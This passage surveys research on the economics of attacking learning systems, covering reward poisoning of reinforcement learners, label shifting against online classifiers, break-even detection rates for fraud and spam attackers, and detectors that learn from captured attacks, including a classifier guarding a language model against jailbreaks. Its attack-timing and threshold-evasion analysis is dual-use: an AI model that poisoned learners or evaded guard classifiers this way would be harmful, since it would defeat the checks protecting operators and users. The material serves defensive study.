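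A better comparison gave both kinds of attacker the same limit on the size of their changes, $\Delta=2$, on rows of 3 to 12 squares. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the length of the row under the best fixed attack found, but only linearly under the adaptive attacks. With $\Delta=0.1$, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones, so watching the victim helps only if the attacker can also make large changes.

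Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, establish a similar limit for Q-learning with costs in place of rewards, describing a region of cost signals within which the attacker can never obtain the policy it wants. Based on their own limit, Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely. Multiplying all rewards by ten widens the gaps, but helps only if the attacker's limit doesn't grow with the scale.

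### Running out of budget early

A limit on the size of each change leaves the attacker free to attack in every round. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a hard budget for the total change. The attacker knows neither the victim's algorithm nor its environment, and wants the victim to learn a given policy. Xu and Singh compare two rules:

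- The adaptive rule lowers the reward when the victim takes an action other than the target action, and otherwise does nothing. If actions are continuous, such as a motor force, the reduction is proportional to the distance from the target action.
- The greedy rule also lowers the reward for other actions, but in addition it raises the reward whenever the victim takes the target action. It therefore spends the maximum in every round.

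The greedy rule sends a stronger signal at first but soon uses up the budget. In MountainCar, the hill-climbing task, the largest permitted change was 3 per step and training lasted 240,000 steps. A budget averaging 0.3 per step would run out after 24,000 steps. Every reward the victim receives after that is genuine and contradicts what it has learned, so the victim corrects itself.

The adaptive rule uses less of its budget as the victim adopts the target policy. If the budget does run out, the victim already prefers the target actions and seldom tries others, so it collects little data that could reverse this preference. With the same budget and the same maximum change, the adaptive rule always brought the victim closer to the target policy than the greedy rule did. It does better because it leaves rounds unchanged when the victim already takes the target action. The total corruption in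 the bandit attacks grows slowly for the same reason.

### Moving the labels of a live stream

If a classifier keeps training on a stream of data, each label an attacker alters changes how it treats later items, whereas attacks on a finished classifier leave it unchanged. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) models this case with a teacher, a student and an attacker. The teacher supplies the correct labels, the student (the victim) updates itself once on each batch, and the attacker shifts the batch's labels a fraction $a$ of the way from the correct ones ($a=0$) to labels of its own choosing ($a=1$).

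The attacker wants the student to end up close to its own labels but also wants to change little. It chooses the sequence of shifts $a_1,a_2,\dots$ that minimises the expected value of

$$\sum_{\mu}\gamma^{\mu}\left[\tfrac12\,C E\,a_\mu^2+\tfrac12\,\text{(mean squared distance between student and attacker's labels)}_\mu\right],$$

where $E$ is the average squared difference between the correct labels and the attacker's, $C$ is the price of changing labels, and $\gamma=0.995$ makes the distant future count slightly less. Every batch adds to the bill as long as the stream runs, so the attacker cares mainly about where the student settles.

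For a linear student and very large batches, the answer is exact. If the attacker always shifts the labels by $a$, the student settles a fraction $a$ of the way from the teacher to the attacker's labels. In units of $E$, the cost per batch is then $\tfrac12(1-a)^2+\tfrac12Ca^2$, which is smallest at

$$a=\frac{1}{1+C}.$$

If the attacker wants every classification reversed, the student stays correct every time, though less confident, until it moves more than halfway to the attacker's labels, after which it is always wrong. The halfway point corresponds to $C=1$. At $C=1.1$ the attacker shifts the labels by 48% and the student's accuracy stays at 100%, while at $C=0.9$ the shift is 53% and accuracy falls to zero. (The paper's accuracy formula has the two sides reversed, but its derivation and experiments agree with this version.) A small reduction in the penalty for changing labels can therefore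 turn an attack that doesn't affect accuracy into complete failure.

With small batches, chance matters and no exact solution exists. Margiotta and colleagues compared four attackers:

- The constant attacker uses the same shift throughout, chosen in advance by simulation.
- The greedy attacker looks one training step ahead. It minimises the price of the present shift plus the student's distance from the target after the next update, multiplied by a weight that it tunes beforehand.
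- The learned attacker uses reinforcement learning to find a rule and knows nothing in advance about how the student learns.
- The clairvoyant attacker knows the entire future stream and plans every shift at once, so no real attacker can do better.

The clairvoyant attacker had the lowest cost and the constant attacker the highest. The greedy attacker's cost was just above the clairvoyant's when the student was a linear model or a single artificial neuron and items arrived one at a time. Its shifts were close to the clairvoyant's but usually slightly larger. Margiotta and colleagues present this result in graphs and words, without a percentage. For a two-layer network, the clairvoyant plan was too hard to compute, so it is unknown how far the greedy attacker falls short of it.

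This greedy rule does well because its weight on the next step accounts for the effects on all later steps. In the linear model, the best weight is proportional to the time the student takes to forget what it has learned. The rule also adapts to each item, shifting labels a lot where the correct and desired answers differ widely and hardly at all where they are close. At $C=1$, with single items, it brings the student 75% of the way to the attacker's labels with an average shift of 25%, according to the paper's formulas. The best constant attack needs an average shift of 50% to bring the student halfway. Ignoring random fluctuations, the greedy attacker's cost per step is 0.125 in units of $E$, half the constant attacker's 0.25.

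This advantage shrinks if the attacker must apply the same shift to every item in a batch. With ten items per batch the student gets only 55% of the way, and with very large batches 50%. An attacker who can set the shift for each item separately moves the student 75% of the way at any batch size. Mixing in data from a trusted source helps the defender somewhat. If the attacker can reach only half of the labels in a large batch and doesn't account for the clean ones, changing labels in effect uses twice as much of the budget, and accuracy collapses only when $C$ is below ½.

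Margiotta and colleagues repeated the greedy attack on four kinds of classifier, using handwritten digits and photographs of cats and dogs. Accuracy collapsed in all of them once the attack passed a critical strength. In the two largest networks only the final layer was learning, and the results for one of the smaller networks come from single runs.

### Which thresholds favour no attack

When $\Delta$ is below Zhang and colleagues' lower limit, no number of attacks can cause a lasting change of policy. Not attacking is therefore optimal for an attacker that gains only from such a change and whose attacks use any resources at all. An attacker that gains from temporary confusion may still attack, since the theorem doesn't cover the early rounds.

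Jun and colleagues describe the same problem in bandits. An attacker who lowers the reward of every arm except the target by a constant amount succeeds only if that amount exceeds the largest margin by which any of those arms beats the target. Otherwise the victim settles on an arm that still looks better than the target, and the attacker alters rewards in almost every round without achieving anything. An attacker who can't lower rewards by more than that margin does better to leave them alone.

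The critical strength in the teacher-student model is different because the attacker in that model should always attack a little. The best shift, $1/(1+C)$, gets smaller as $C$ rises but never reaches zero, because the penalty for attacking depends on the square of the shift and is almost zero for very small shifts. The threshold at $C=1$ matters to the decision to stop only if the attacker gains from wrong classifications alone. When batches are large, such an attacker gains nothing from shifts that leave the student less than halfway to the target labels, so one who can't shift labels further should do nothing.

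Adding a fixed penalty $f$ for each altered batch, again in units of $E$, would change the result, though Margiotta and colleagues don't include one. If the student learns slowly, only the average shift matters, so the attacker can leave some batches alone and alter others more. The total penalty is lowest when each altered batch is shifted by $\sqrt{2f/C}$, and moving the student then adds a penalty of $\sqrt{2Cf}$ per unit of distance. The first small movement is worth 1 per unit, so the attacker should not attack if $f$ is above $1/(2C)$. At $C=1$ and $f=0.4$, just below that limit, the best plan alters about one batch in eight and shifts its labels by 89%.

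When each fake log record has a price, the attacker should also attack either for the whole run or not at all. The number of records needed to keep the target in first place for the first $t$ rounds grows like $t^{2/3}$, while the attacker's gain grows in proportion to $t$. Each additional round therefore takes fewer records than the one before, so if attacking the whole run isn't worthwhile, attacking part of it isn't either. In the example with ten options and a million rounds, the attacker needs 124,000 records, or about one for every eight rounds. The attack isn't worthwhile if a record costs more than about eight times the value of a round on the target. Over ten million rounds, this limit rises to about 16 times, so a system that runs longer is a more attractive target.

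### Training against poisoned rewards

ExpRb's defence depends on an assumed attack budget, but a defender seldom knows the real one. A system can instead learn its defence from examples of attacks. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) applies this approach to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that makes decisions from a list of its past actions and rewards. The transformer's internal parameters are fixed once it is in use. It still learns because the list grows with each step, and an attacker can poison the rewards on the list.

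The training uses a set of practice tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the victim's true reward, with a penalty for exceeding a budget, while the victim learns to use the poisoned list to name the best action. Sasnauskas and colleagues report that their system clearly outperformed standard bandit algorithms under a learned attacker, including algorithms designed to withstand corrupted rewards. They also found that the benefit carried over to attackers that adapt to the victim and to tasks with several states. They say that earlier methods for similar systems, such as a 2025 technique called LHF that filters the training histories, protect against random noise but not against deliberate attacks.

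The method requires the best action for each practice task to be known, and the practice tasks have to resemble the real ones. Both requirements may be hard to meet outside a simulator. During training, each reward also has the same fixed chance of being open to alteration, so the victim never faces an attacker that saves its budget for the rounds in which the victim explores.

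## When attacking a fraud or spam classifier does not pay

Fraudsters who alter payments to get past a bank's classifier, and spammers who reword messages to get past a filter, usually do so for money. They can therefore measure rewards, costs and penalties in the same unit and compare attacking with not attacking.

### The break-even detection rate

Let $r$ be the reward for a successful attack, $c$ the cost of trying, $f$ the penalty if the classifier detects the attack, and $p$ the probability that it does. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, study people who try to fool face-recognition systems with forged faces, and write the attacker's expected payoff as

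$$r(1-p)-f\,p-c.$$

Staying away is worth 0. The attacker should therefore attack only if $(1-p)\,r$ exceeds $p\,f+c$, which means

$$p<\frac{r-c}{r+f}.$$

If an undetected attempt earns 100, a detected one incurs a penalty of 50, and every attempt costs 20, attacking loses money on average once the detection rate exceeds 80/150, or about 53%. The attacker gains an average of 5 per attempt at a detection rate of 50% and loses an average of 10 at 60%.

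| Change to the example | Attack pays if detection is below |
|---|---|
| none | 53% |
| penalty rises to 100 | 40% |
| cost rises to 40 | 40% |
| reward rises to 200 | 72% |
| no penalty | 80% |
| no cost | 67% |

Adding 20 to the cost of an attempt deters as much as adding 50 to the penalty, because the attacker pays the cost on every attempt and the penalty only when detected.

If these numbers stay the same from one attempt to the next, a larger attack budget doesn't make attacking worthwhile, as in the six-step example with a cost of 10 per attack. (Costs that climb with each attempt can also stop an attacker who began at a profit.)

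### Too expensive or out of reach

An attacker may also stay away because its budget is too small. Suppose a forger can choose between two fakes, with the same reward and penalty as before. A crude one costs 5 and is caught 70% of the time, for an average net loss of 10. A good one costs 40 and is caught 20% of the time, for an average net gain of 30. A forger with a budget of 30 can afford only the crude fake, so it does better not to attack. If it could borrow another 10, it would buy the good fake and attack. But if the defender learns to catch the good fake 60% of the time, that fake loses 30 on average, and the forger would not use it even with a loan.

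Khodabakhsh and Akhtar exclude attacks that exceed the attacker's budget and assign no cost to the rest, so the attacker picks the remaining attack with the lowest detection rate. A defender against this attacker should raise its lowest detection rate, since a high average rate doesn't help if one kind of fake gets through.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) compares two kinds of attacker on data such as payment records and loan applications. One has a fixed budget for each case, and the other attacks only if the gain minus the cost reaches a set margin. The second attacker will spend at most the gain minus that margin, so the limit rises with the gain.

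Suppose two fraudulent payments are worth \$200 and \$2,000, and disguising either one costs \$150. An attacker with \$100 can disguise neither. A wealthy attacker who will accept any profit disguises both, for net gains of \$50 and \$1,850. If the defender raises the cost of a disguise to \$300, the wealthy attacker disguises only the larger payment. Kireev and colleagues found that training a classifier to resist fixed-budget attackers, which treats every case as equally important, can make it less robust against attackers who value some cases more. Training against profit-seeking attackers worked well against both kinds. The attackers in their study can test an altered record on the classifier before using it, so they are harder to deter than attackers who are penalized for failed attempts.

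### When neither side may want to bother

The detection rate depends on which classifier the defender chooses. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) models this as a game in which both sides choose at the same time. The defender picks one of several classifiers. The attacker controls some share of the inputs and either picks an attack method or leaves those inputs unchanged.

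The attacker has two kinds of cost. Initial costs cover studying the target, training a substitute model and buying hardware. Ongoing costs arise for each altered input and are mostly for computing. Each success brings a reward and each failure a penalty. Per input, an attack pays only if its success rate exceeds

$$\mu=\frac{c+f}{r+f},$$

where $c$ is the ongoing cost. This is the earlier condition written in terms of success instead of detection. For the example it gives 70/150, or about 47%.

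Initial costs drop out of this condition because Samsinger and colleagues assume that the attacker has already paid them, even if it then decides not to attack. They list this assumption among their debatable simplifications. Without it, the decision also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. An attacker that gains 20 per attempt but must first spend 1,000 on a substitute model needs more than 50 attempts to make a profit. If it has only 30 stolen cards, it should not attack, even though each attempt would be profitable without the initial cost.

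The paper solves the smallest version of the game, with one attack method and two models. The standard model is better on ordinary inputs, and the robust model, trained on altered inputs, is better on those. Suppose the standard model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 10% of altered ones, and the robust model on 87% and 50%. The attack then succeeds 90% of the time against the first and 50% against the second. With the reward still 100 and the cost 20, the penalty decides what the attacker does:

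| Penalty for a failed attack | Success rate needed | Attack pays against |
|---|---|---|
| below 60 | below 50% | both models |
| 60 to 700 | 50% to 90% | the standard model only |
| above 700 | above 90% | neither model |

In the bottom row the attacker never attacks, and the defender can use the standard model without worry. In the other rows the defender has to weigh a loss of 8 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs against a gain of 40 points on altered ones. If both models cost the same to run and all errors are equally bad, the robust model is worth using only if the altered share of all inputs exceeds

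$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}=\frac{8}{8+40}\approx 17\%,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the loss and $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ the gain. An attacker who controls less than 17% of the inputs therefore faces the standard model whatever it does, and in the top two rows it attacks every input it can.

If the attacker controls more than that and the penalty is in the middle range, no fixed pair of choices is stable. Attacks make the defender switch to the robust model, the attacker then stops, and the defender switches back. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random. The defender mixes its models so that attacks succeed just often enough for the attacker to break even. The attacker alters 17% of all inputs, which makes the models equally good for the defender.

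A heavier penalty lets the defender use the more accurate standard model more often, but it does not change the number of attacks until it passes 700. At a penalty of 100 the defender uses the standard model 25% of the time, and at 300 it does so 75% of the time. The attacker alters 17% of inputs in both cases. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real opponents would settle into this equilibrium, because a small change by either side pushes the other to choose one option every time.

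Samsinger and colleagues' own figures come from published classifiers for the CIFAR-10 photographs. In one family of models, robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the robust version was worth using only if more than about 17% of inputs were altered. In another family the threshold was about 10%, and the version its developers recommended was the best choice only above about 30%. They think real attackers control a far smaller share of inputs, perhaps 1%, so a rational defender would often not use robust training. They also think an attacker would usually attack, because penalties for this kind of crime were rare when they wrote and rewards far exceeded computing costs. This put $\mu$ close to zero, so almost any chance of success justified an attack.

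The advice to the defender depends heavily on assuming that all errors are equally bad. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money out of reach. If an error on an altered input is ten times as costly as an ordinary one, the limit in the example falls from 17% to 2%.

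### Why a fixed threshold invites attacks

Many classifiers flag anything above a threshold, and an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, show that the defender's best reply is to draw the threshold at random. Their defender can't tell in advance whether a user is an attacker, and incurs a loss from every false alarm. The attacker chooses how hard to attack and keeps the reward even if the classifier later flags the attack. This model fits a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it. As the paper notes, it doesn't fit spam, which earns nothing if the filter blocks it.

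In one numerical example, a user accesses a server up to 100 times. One user in five is an attacker, and normal users access the server about 20 times on average. An attacker gains 1 per access and loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. If the defender flagged everyone with more than 30 accesses, every attacker would stop at 30. In equilibrium, the defender instead picks the threshold at random, giving each value in a range a probability of 1/120. Within that range, one more access earns the attacker 1 but raises its chance of detection by 1/120, an expected loss of 1, so it gains nothing by going further.

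By the paper's formulas, the random thresholds start at 24, and the attacker's expected payoff is 23 for any number of accesses from 23 up. Even 100 accesses escape detection 36% of the time, because flagging busy users more often would cause too many false alarms. The attacker mimics the busiest normal users by choosing each number of accesses roughly as often as they do.

The attacker in this model always attacks, since 23 accesses are always safe. The model has no setup cost, but one above 23 would change that. Deterrence would be partly self-defeating, because if attackers fell from one user in five to one in ten, false alarms would matter more to the defender and the safe number of accesses would rise to 25.

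### Guessing the attacker's costs

Both games assume that each side knows the other's costs and rewards, which a bank or an email provider hardly ever does. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, let the defender describe its uncertainty with probability distributions instead. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a possible set of costs, rewards and beliefs for the attacker.
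2. Work out what an attacker with those values would do to a given message, including leaving it alone.
3. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which the attacker makes a particular change is the estimated probability of that change.
4. When a message arrives, add up the probabilities of all the spam messages that an attacker might have turned into it, and compare the total with the probability that it is an ordinary message, weighting both by the cost of a mistake.

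One experiment used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and represented each email only by which of 54 words it contained. The simulated spammer gained 5 if a message got through and lost 5 if the filter caught it. It could add one word to the message, which reduced its gain by 0.5. Because getting through was worth 10 more than being caught, a spammer maximizing expected gain benefits from adding a word only if it lowers the chance of being caught by more than 5 percentage points. Adding a word therefore can't help if that chance is already 5% or less.

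The added words badly hurt a standard filter's performance. The new filter kept its accuracy above 90% and did better on the altered mail than the standard filter did on the original mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that adding a word takes so little effort that spam rarely arrives unaltered. A message that looks exactly like unaltered spam is then probably legitimate, so the filter raises fewer false alarms. The gain depends on guessing correctly how much effort altering a message takes. If real spammers found it too much trouble, the same reasoning would lead the filter to let more plain spam through.

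In this test, the defender estimated the cost of a word well, putting it between 0.4 and 0.6 when the true cost was 0.5. Accuracy stayed above 87% when the researchers made the defender misjudge the spammer's beliefs about detection. An error in the costs themselves, say by a factor of ten, would be a harder test.

### Cheaper ways in

So far we have assumed that the alternative to attacking is doing nothing. But a criminal usually has other ways to make money, and attacking a classifier is worthwhile only if it earns more than the best of them. If a simpler fraud nets 30, the attacker in the first example should attack only when the classifier's detection rate is below 33%, rather than below 53%.

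Raff and colleagues argue that most organizations are unlikely to face adversarial machine learning attacks because attackers have easier alternatives. Malware authors can hide their code from antivirus programs with off-the-shelf packing tools. Changing a medical record is an easier way to falsify a diagnosis than altering the scan undetectably. Copying a commercial translation service by querying it would take more than 5,000 separate attacks to cover every pair of languages, so building a new one would make as much sense. Attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model also do much worse than laboratory results suggest. In tests cited by Raff and colleagues, such attackers succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

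Attackers' behavior also supports this conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) say that abundant evidence shows attackers using simple tactics. Most attacks in the research literature instead rely on gradients, which show how each small change to an input would shift a model's output. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of spammers who misspell words that filters associate with spam.

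Misspelling a word is still an attack on the classifier, and it costs almost nothing. Since there is also no penalty for getting caught, it pays at any detection rate below 100%. The evidence suggests that attackers avoid expensive methods when cheap ones work, not that they leave classifiers alone.

The general argument also fits fraud classifiers poorly. Raff and colleagues make an exception for banks, where the rewards are high enough to attract constant attacks, and for governments and companies whose models end up inside other companies' products. In one of their cases, a tax office in China used face recognition to validate invoices, and attackers got past it with stolen photographs and deepfakes and collected \$77 million. A stronger identity check, such as in-person registration, would have been a simpler remedy than a better classifier.

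### If attacks become cheaper

Raff and colleagues expect their own conclusion to expire. As companies fix their ordinary security problems, they write, an attack on the model will eventually become the route that takes the least effort. A fall in the price of such attacks would bring that day closer, and the break-even condition shows by how much. Take a reward of 100 and an attack that costs 60, mostly in skilled labour:

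| Cost of an attack | Pays below, with a penalty of 50 | Pays below, with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27% detection | 40% detection |
| 5 | 63% | 95% |
| 0 | 67% | 100% |

If detected attackers face a penalty, a detection rate above 67% deters them even when an attempt costs nothing. Without the penalty, deterrence almost disappears once the attack is cheap. Samsinger and colleagues mention law enforcement as one way to raise the success rate an attacker needs, and it becomes more valuable as the attacker's other costs fall.

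Recent work gives only indirect evidence about prices. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a wider search for the best alteration made attacks more successful, but only up to a point, so cheaper computing alone would not make every attack succeed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detection systems are simple blind changes, which were already cheap and require neither knowledge of the model nor access to it. The current price of the more effective methods remains an open question, and a defender who relies on an estimate from 2021 or 2023 may be counting on a deterrent that no longer exists.

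Kireev and colleagues offer a way for a defender to plan without knowing the attacker's exact costs. A lower bound is enough, because a classifier that withstands attackers with those costs also withstands attackers with higher costs. The defender has to lower the bound when prices fall.

A fall in the price of attacks affects attackers who stay away because they lack the money differently from those who stay away because attacking would lose them money. If the price of the good fake falls from 40 to 10, the forger with 30 to spend can now afford it and, at a detection rate of 20%, gains 60 per attempt. At a detection rate of 60%, an attacker would only break even at the new price. A defender who is safe only because attackers are short of money can therefore lose that protection all at once.

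## Detectors that make each further attack costlier

The break-even condition for fraud assumes a fixed detection rate, but many detectors change in response to attacks. Some defenders retrain their detector on every attack they catch, which permanently lowers the attacker's chances, so the attacker has to decide when to give up. Other defences become stricter after recent activity and relax when it stops, so the attacker has to decide how long to wait between attacks.

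### Learning from captured attacks

Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks*, model the first case. The attacker wants to make $k$ steps of progress, such as infecting $k$ computers, and has a budget of $T$ attempts. The state is a pair $(i,l)$, where $i$ counts the steps made so far and $l$ counts the attempts that the defender has captured and studied. Both start at zero. In each attempt:

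- the detector blocks the attack with probability $f(l)$, which rises with the number of captures
- an attack that gets through makes progress with probability $p$
- the defender captures a sample with probability $\gamma$, whether or not the detector blocked the attack.

(Decoy computers can add further captures, which the figures below exclude.) Each attempt therefore makes progress with probability $p\,(1-f(l))$. The attacker knows $i$ but not $l$.

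In the paper's main example, the chance of getting past the detector falls with the number of captures $l$ as $d/(l+2)^2$. Suppose $p=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $d=4$, so that the detector blocks nothing at first.

| Captures so far | Chance of getting past the detector | Average attempts per step of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 |
| 8 | 4% | 250 |
| 18 | 1% | 1,000 |

Each attempt may use no more of the attacker's budget than before, but each step of progress now uses a hundred times as much. The attacker also can't erase the detector's record of its past attempts, whereas a lying adviser can regain credibility by telling the truth.

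With these numbers, an attacker with a million attempts does hardly better than one with a hundred. The attacker makes two attempts per capture on average, so the expected progress between one capture and the next is $2\times0.1\times4/(l+2)^2$. Summed over infinitely many captures, this is only 0.52 steps, and about 87% of it comes before the tenth capture, which takes around 20 attempts.

Valizadeh and van Dijk prove a bound on the chance that the attacker gets lucky and reaches a large objective anyway:

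$$\Pr[k\text{ steps in }T\text{ attempts}]\;\le\;\frac{e^{1/(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma}\;T^{\,1+1/(1-\gamma)}\left[\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,p\,d\right]^{k}.$$

The bound holds for budgets up to $e^{k(1-\gamma)/\gamma-1}$. It grows polynomially in the budget $T$ but, if the bracket is below 1, shrinks exponentially in the number of steps $k$, so a slightly larger $k$ offsets a much larger budget. With the numbers above, the bound is $14.8\,T^3\times0.4^k$. The chance of making 39 steps is therefore below 1% with 10,000 attempts, as is the chance of making 46 steps with 100,000 attempts. The bound is very conservative, given that the average attacker makes about half a step.

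If attempts cost money, the attacker should stop much earlier. Suppose a step is worth 100 and an attempt costs 1. After $l$ captures, an attempt earns $40/(l+2)^2$ on average. This exceeds the cost only up to the fourth capture, so the attacker should stop at the fifth, after about ten attempts, with an average net gain of 29. A greedy rule that compares the present gain with the present cost is optimal here because the odds only get worse. The rule requires the attacker to know $l$, which in this model it can only estimate from the number of attempts it has made.

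### How fast the detector has to learn

Valizadeh and van Dijk show that if the detector always misses at least a fixed share $\tau$ of attacks, however many the defender has captured, the attacker succeeds with probability at least $1-k(1-\tau p)^{T/k}$. This bound approaches 1 as the number of attempts $T$ grows. If the detector always misses at least 10% of attacks, and $p=0.1$ as before, an attacker with 20,000 attempts makes 20 steps with a probability above 99.9%.

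Between these two cases, the outcome depends on the speed of learning. If the chance of getting through falls like $1/l^a$, total expected progress is finite when $a$ is above 1 and grows without limit otherwise. Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019), in *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes*, find the same dividing line for a computer worm, which spreads by itself from machine to machine. The number of infected machines stays under a fixed limit when $a$ is above 1, grows with the logarithm of time $t$ when $a=1$, and grows like $t^{1-a}$ when $a$ is below 1.

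Their example has 350,000 vulnerable machines among the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. The defender captures one malicious packet in a thousand, and a packet's chance of getting through after $l$ captures is $(1000/(1000+l))^a$. The limit is 83 infected machines for $a=2$ and 42 for $a=3$. It doesn't depend on how fast the worm scans for new victims, because faster scanning also gives the defender more samples.

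The detector also has to start learning early. If it blocks nothing until the defender has 100 samples, an attacker with $p=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$ makes about 20 steps before then, compared with half a step in total against the detector that learns from the first capture. In general, the objective an attacker has an even chance of reaching grows in proportion to this delay, plus the logarithm of the budget.

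Both papers assume the learning curve, and Valizadeh and van Dijk leave measuring it to future work. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured something close to it for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Their detector is a trained classifier that checks each prompt before the model answers. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had another language model generate roughly a thousand variations for each, and trained the classifier further on these variations.

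New attacks using the same strategies then succeeded 99.6% less often, averaged over three target models. For altered versions of the strategies, absent from the classifier's training data, the reduction was 93.6%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. By comparison, one capture in the inverse-square example lowers the attacker's chance by only 56%.

An attacker facing such a detector can use each strategy about once. But the defender has to notice the first success, which Peng and colleagues assume it can do by reviewing the model's answers afterwards. The defender would also have no captured examples of a strategy unlike any of the six. Valizadeh and van Dijk treat each method of attack as a separate game with its own learning curve, and conclude that the attacker needs to find only one method that the defender learns too slowly.

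### Resting between attacks

The cost of an attack can also rise with recent attacks. Suppose an attack costs 2 + 4m, where m is a memory of past attacks that starts at zero. At each step m halves, then increases by 0.5 if the attacker attacked. Every attack does 3.5 units of damage.

The first attack costs 2 and has a net gain of 1.5. A second attack immediately afterwards costs 4, which is more than the damage it does, so the attacker would have done better to stop after one. The pair costs 6. If the attacks are three steps apart, the memory falls to 1/8 before the second attack, which then costs 2.5 and has a net gain of 1. The pair then costs 4.5.

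Each attack adds $4\times2^{-g}$ to the cost of any attack $g$ steps later. Longer pauses between attacks lower the cost of each attack but leave room for fewer, so the best pause length balances these two effects. The table shows the long-run gain from attacking at regular intervals.

| Attack | Cost of each attack | Net gain per attack | Net gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| every step | 6.00 | −2.50 | −2.500 |
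| every 2nd step | 3.33 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| every 3rd step | 2.57 | 0.93 | 0.310 |
| every 4th step | 2.27 | 1.23 | 0.308 |
| every 5th step | 2.13 | 1.37 | 0.274 |

A greedy rule that attacks whenever the damage exceeds the current cost ends up attacking every second step. Each attack yields a small net gain, but overall the rule gains only about a quarter as much as the best periodic schedule. The gap is smaller over seven steps, where the greedy rule nets 2.44 and the best schedule, which attacks at steps 1, 4 and 7, nets 3.44.

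Pausing between attacks does not always help the attacker, since the whiteness monitor that ud din and colleagues studied detects isolated attacks more easily than consecutive ones.

### An attacker who watches a satellite

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *STARDIS*, use a cost of this kind in a model of attacks on a satellite. The satellite's computer has to divide its capacity between its mission and an intrusion-detection system, which scans for attacks from time to time. The attacker tries to intercept the satellite's status reports to find out when it is poorly guarded. It chooses $x_t=1$ (attack) or $x_t=0$ (wait) at each step to maximise the average of

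$$\alpha(1-z_t)\,x_t-\beta\,(1+k\,a_{t-1})\,x_t,\qquad a_t=(1-\eta)\,a_{t-1}+\eta\,x_t .$$

Here $z_t$ is the idle share of the computer's capacity, so the reward is largest when the computer is busy and has little capacity left for detection. The memory $a_t$ rises with each attack and fades at a rate set by $\eta$. The illustration above uses this formula with $\beta=2$, $k=2$, $\eta=1/2$ and a constant reward. Haroon and colleagues' jamming penalty squared a similar running average.

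Xiao and colleagues rejected a hard limit on the number of attacks in favor of a soft cost for the risk of exposure, which builds up with frequent attacks and fades with inactivity. They argue that this risk holds sophisticated attackers back, and that such attackers rarely run out of a fixed resource such as battery power. Under a hard limit the attacks eventually end, whereas under the soft cost an attacker who rests enough can continue indefinitely. A battery-powered jammer fits the hard limit better.

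Under the formula, the attacker does best to strike when the satellite's computer is busy and no scan is running, then pause until the detector's memory has faded. If the reward varies, the attacker may also hold back at a moderately busy moment to keep the penalty low for a busier one.

The satellite defends itself by sending false status reports, limited by a "credibility budget" so that the attacker doesn't start to ignore them. It sends false reports when the radio link is clear and truthful ones when the attacker probably can't receive them. At a credibility budget of 0.2, this lowered the attacker's net gain by 13.1% compared with deception that ignored the state of the link, and by more than 35% compared with no deception.

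These baselines are all defences. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the attacker's schedule with a greedy, periodic or random one, so the results don't show how much the attacker gains from good timing. The rising cost also seems to have had little influence on the simulation. The reward weight $\alpha$ was 10 and the cost weight $\beta$ was 0.1. The computer was more than 80% busy on average, so a typical attack gave a reward of about 8 at a base cost of 0.1. By the formula, resting would be worthwhile at that load only if $k$ were above about 40. The false reports, which led the attacker to believe that the detector was active, more easily explain its pauses.

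The detector's performance in this study is a fixed S-shaped function of how often and how long it scans. The detector is not learned, and its performance doesn't change when an attack occurs. The rising cost is an assumption about the attacker's exposure rather than a measured response. Xiao and colleagues name online learning as future work.

### A trained detector with a memory

A trained detector can similarly make further attacks harder. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defense for an image classifier that users can query over the internet. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier has to find a successful alteration by trial and error, which means submitting a long series of nearly identical images. The defender trains a neural network to measure how similar two images are, and stores each user's recent queries.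 If a new query is too similar to several earlier ones, the defender cancels the account.

With this kind of detector, a single query is harmless to the attacker, but the danger grows as queries accumulate. The defender stores queries only for a limited time or up to a limited number, so older ones stop counting, as in the formula. Chen and colleagues measure the attacker's cost by the number of accounts it loses before it succeeds, since each new account may require a credit card or phone number.

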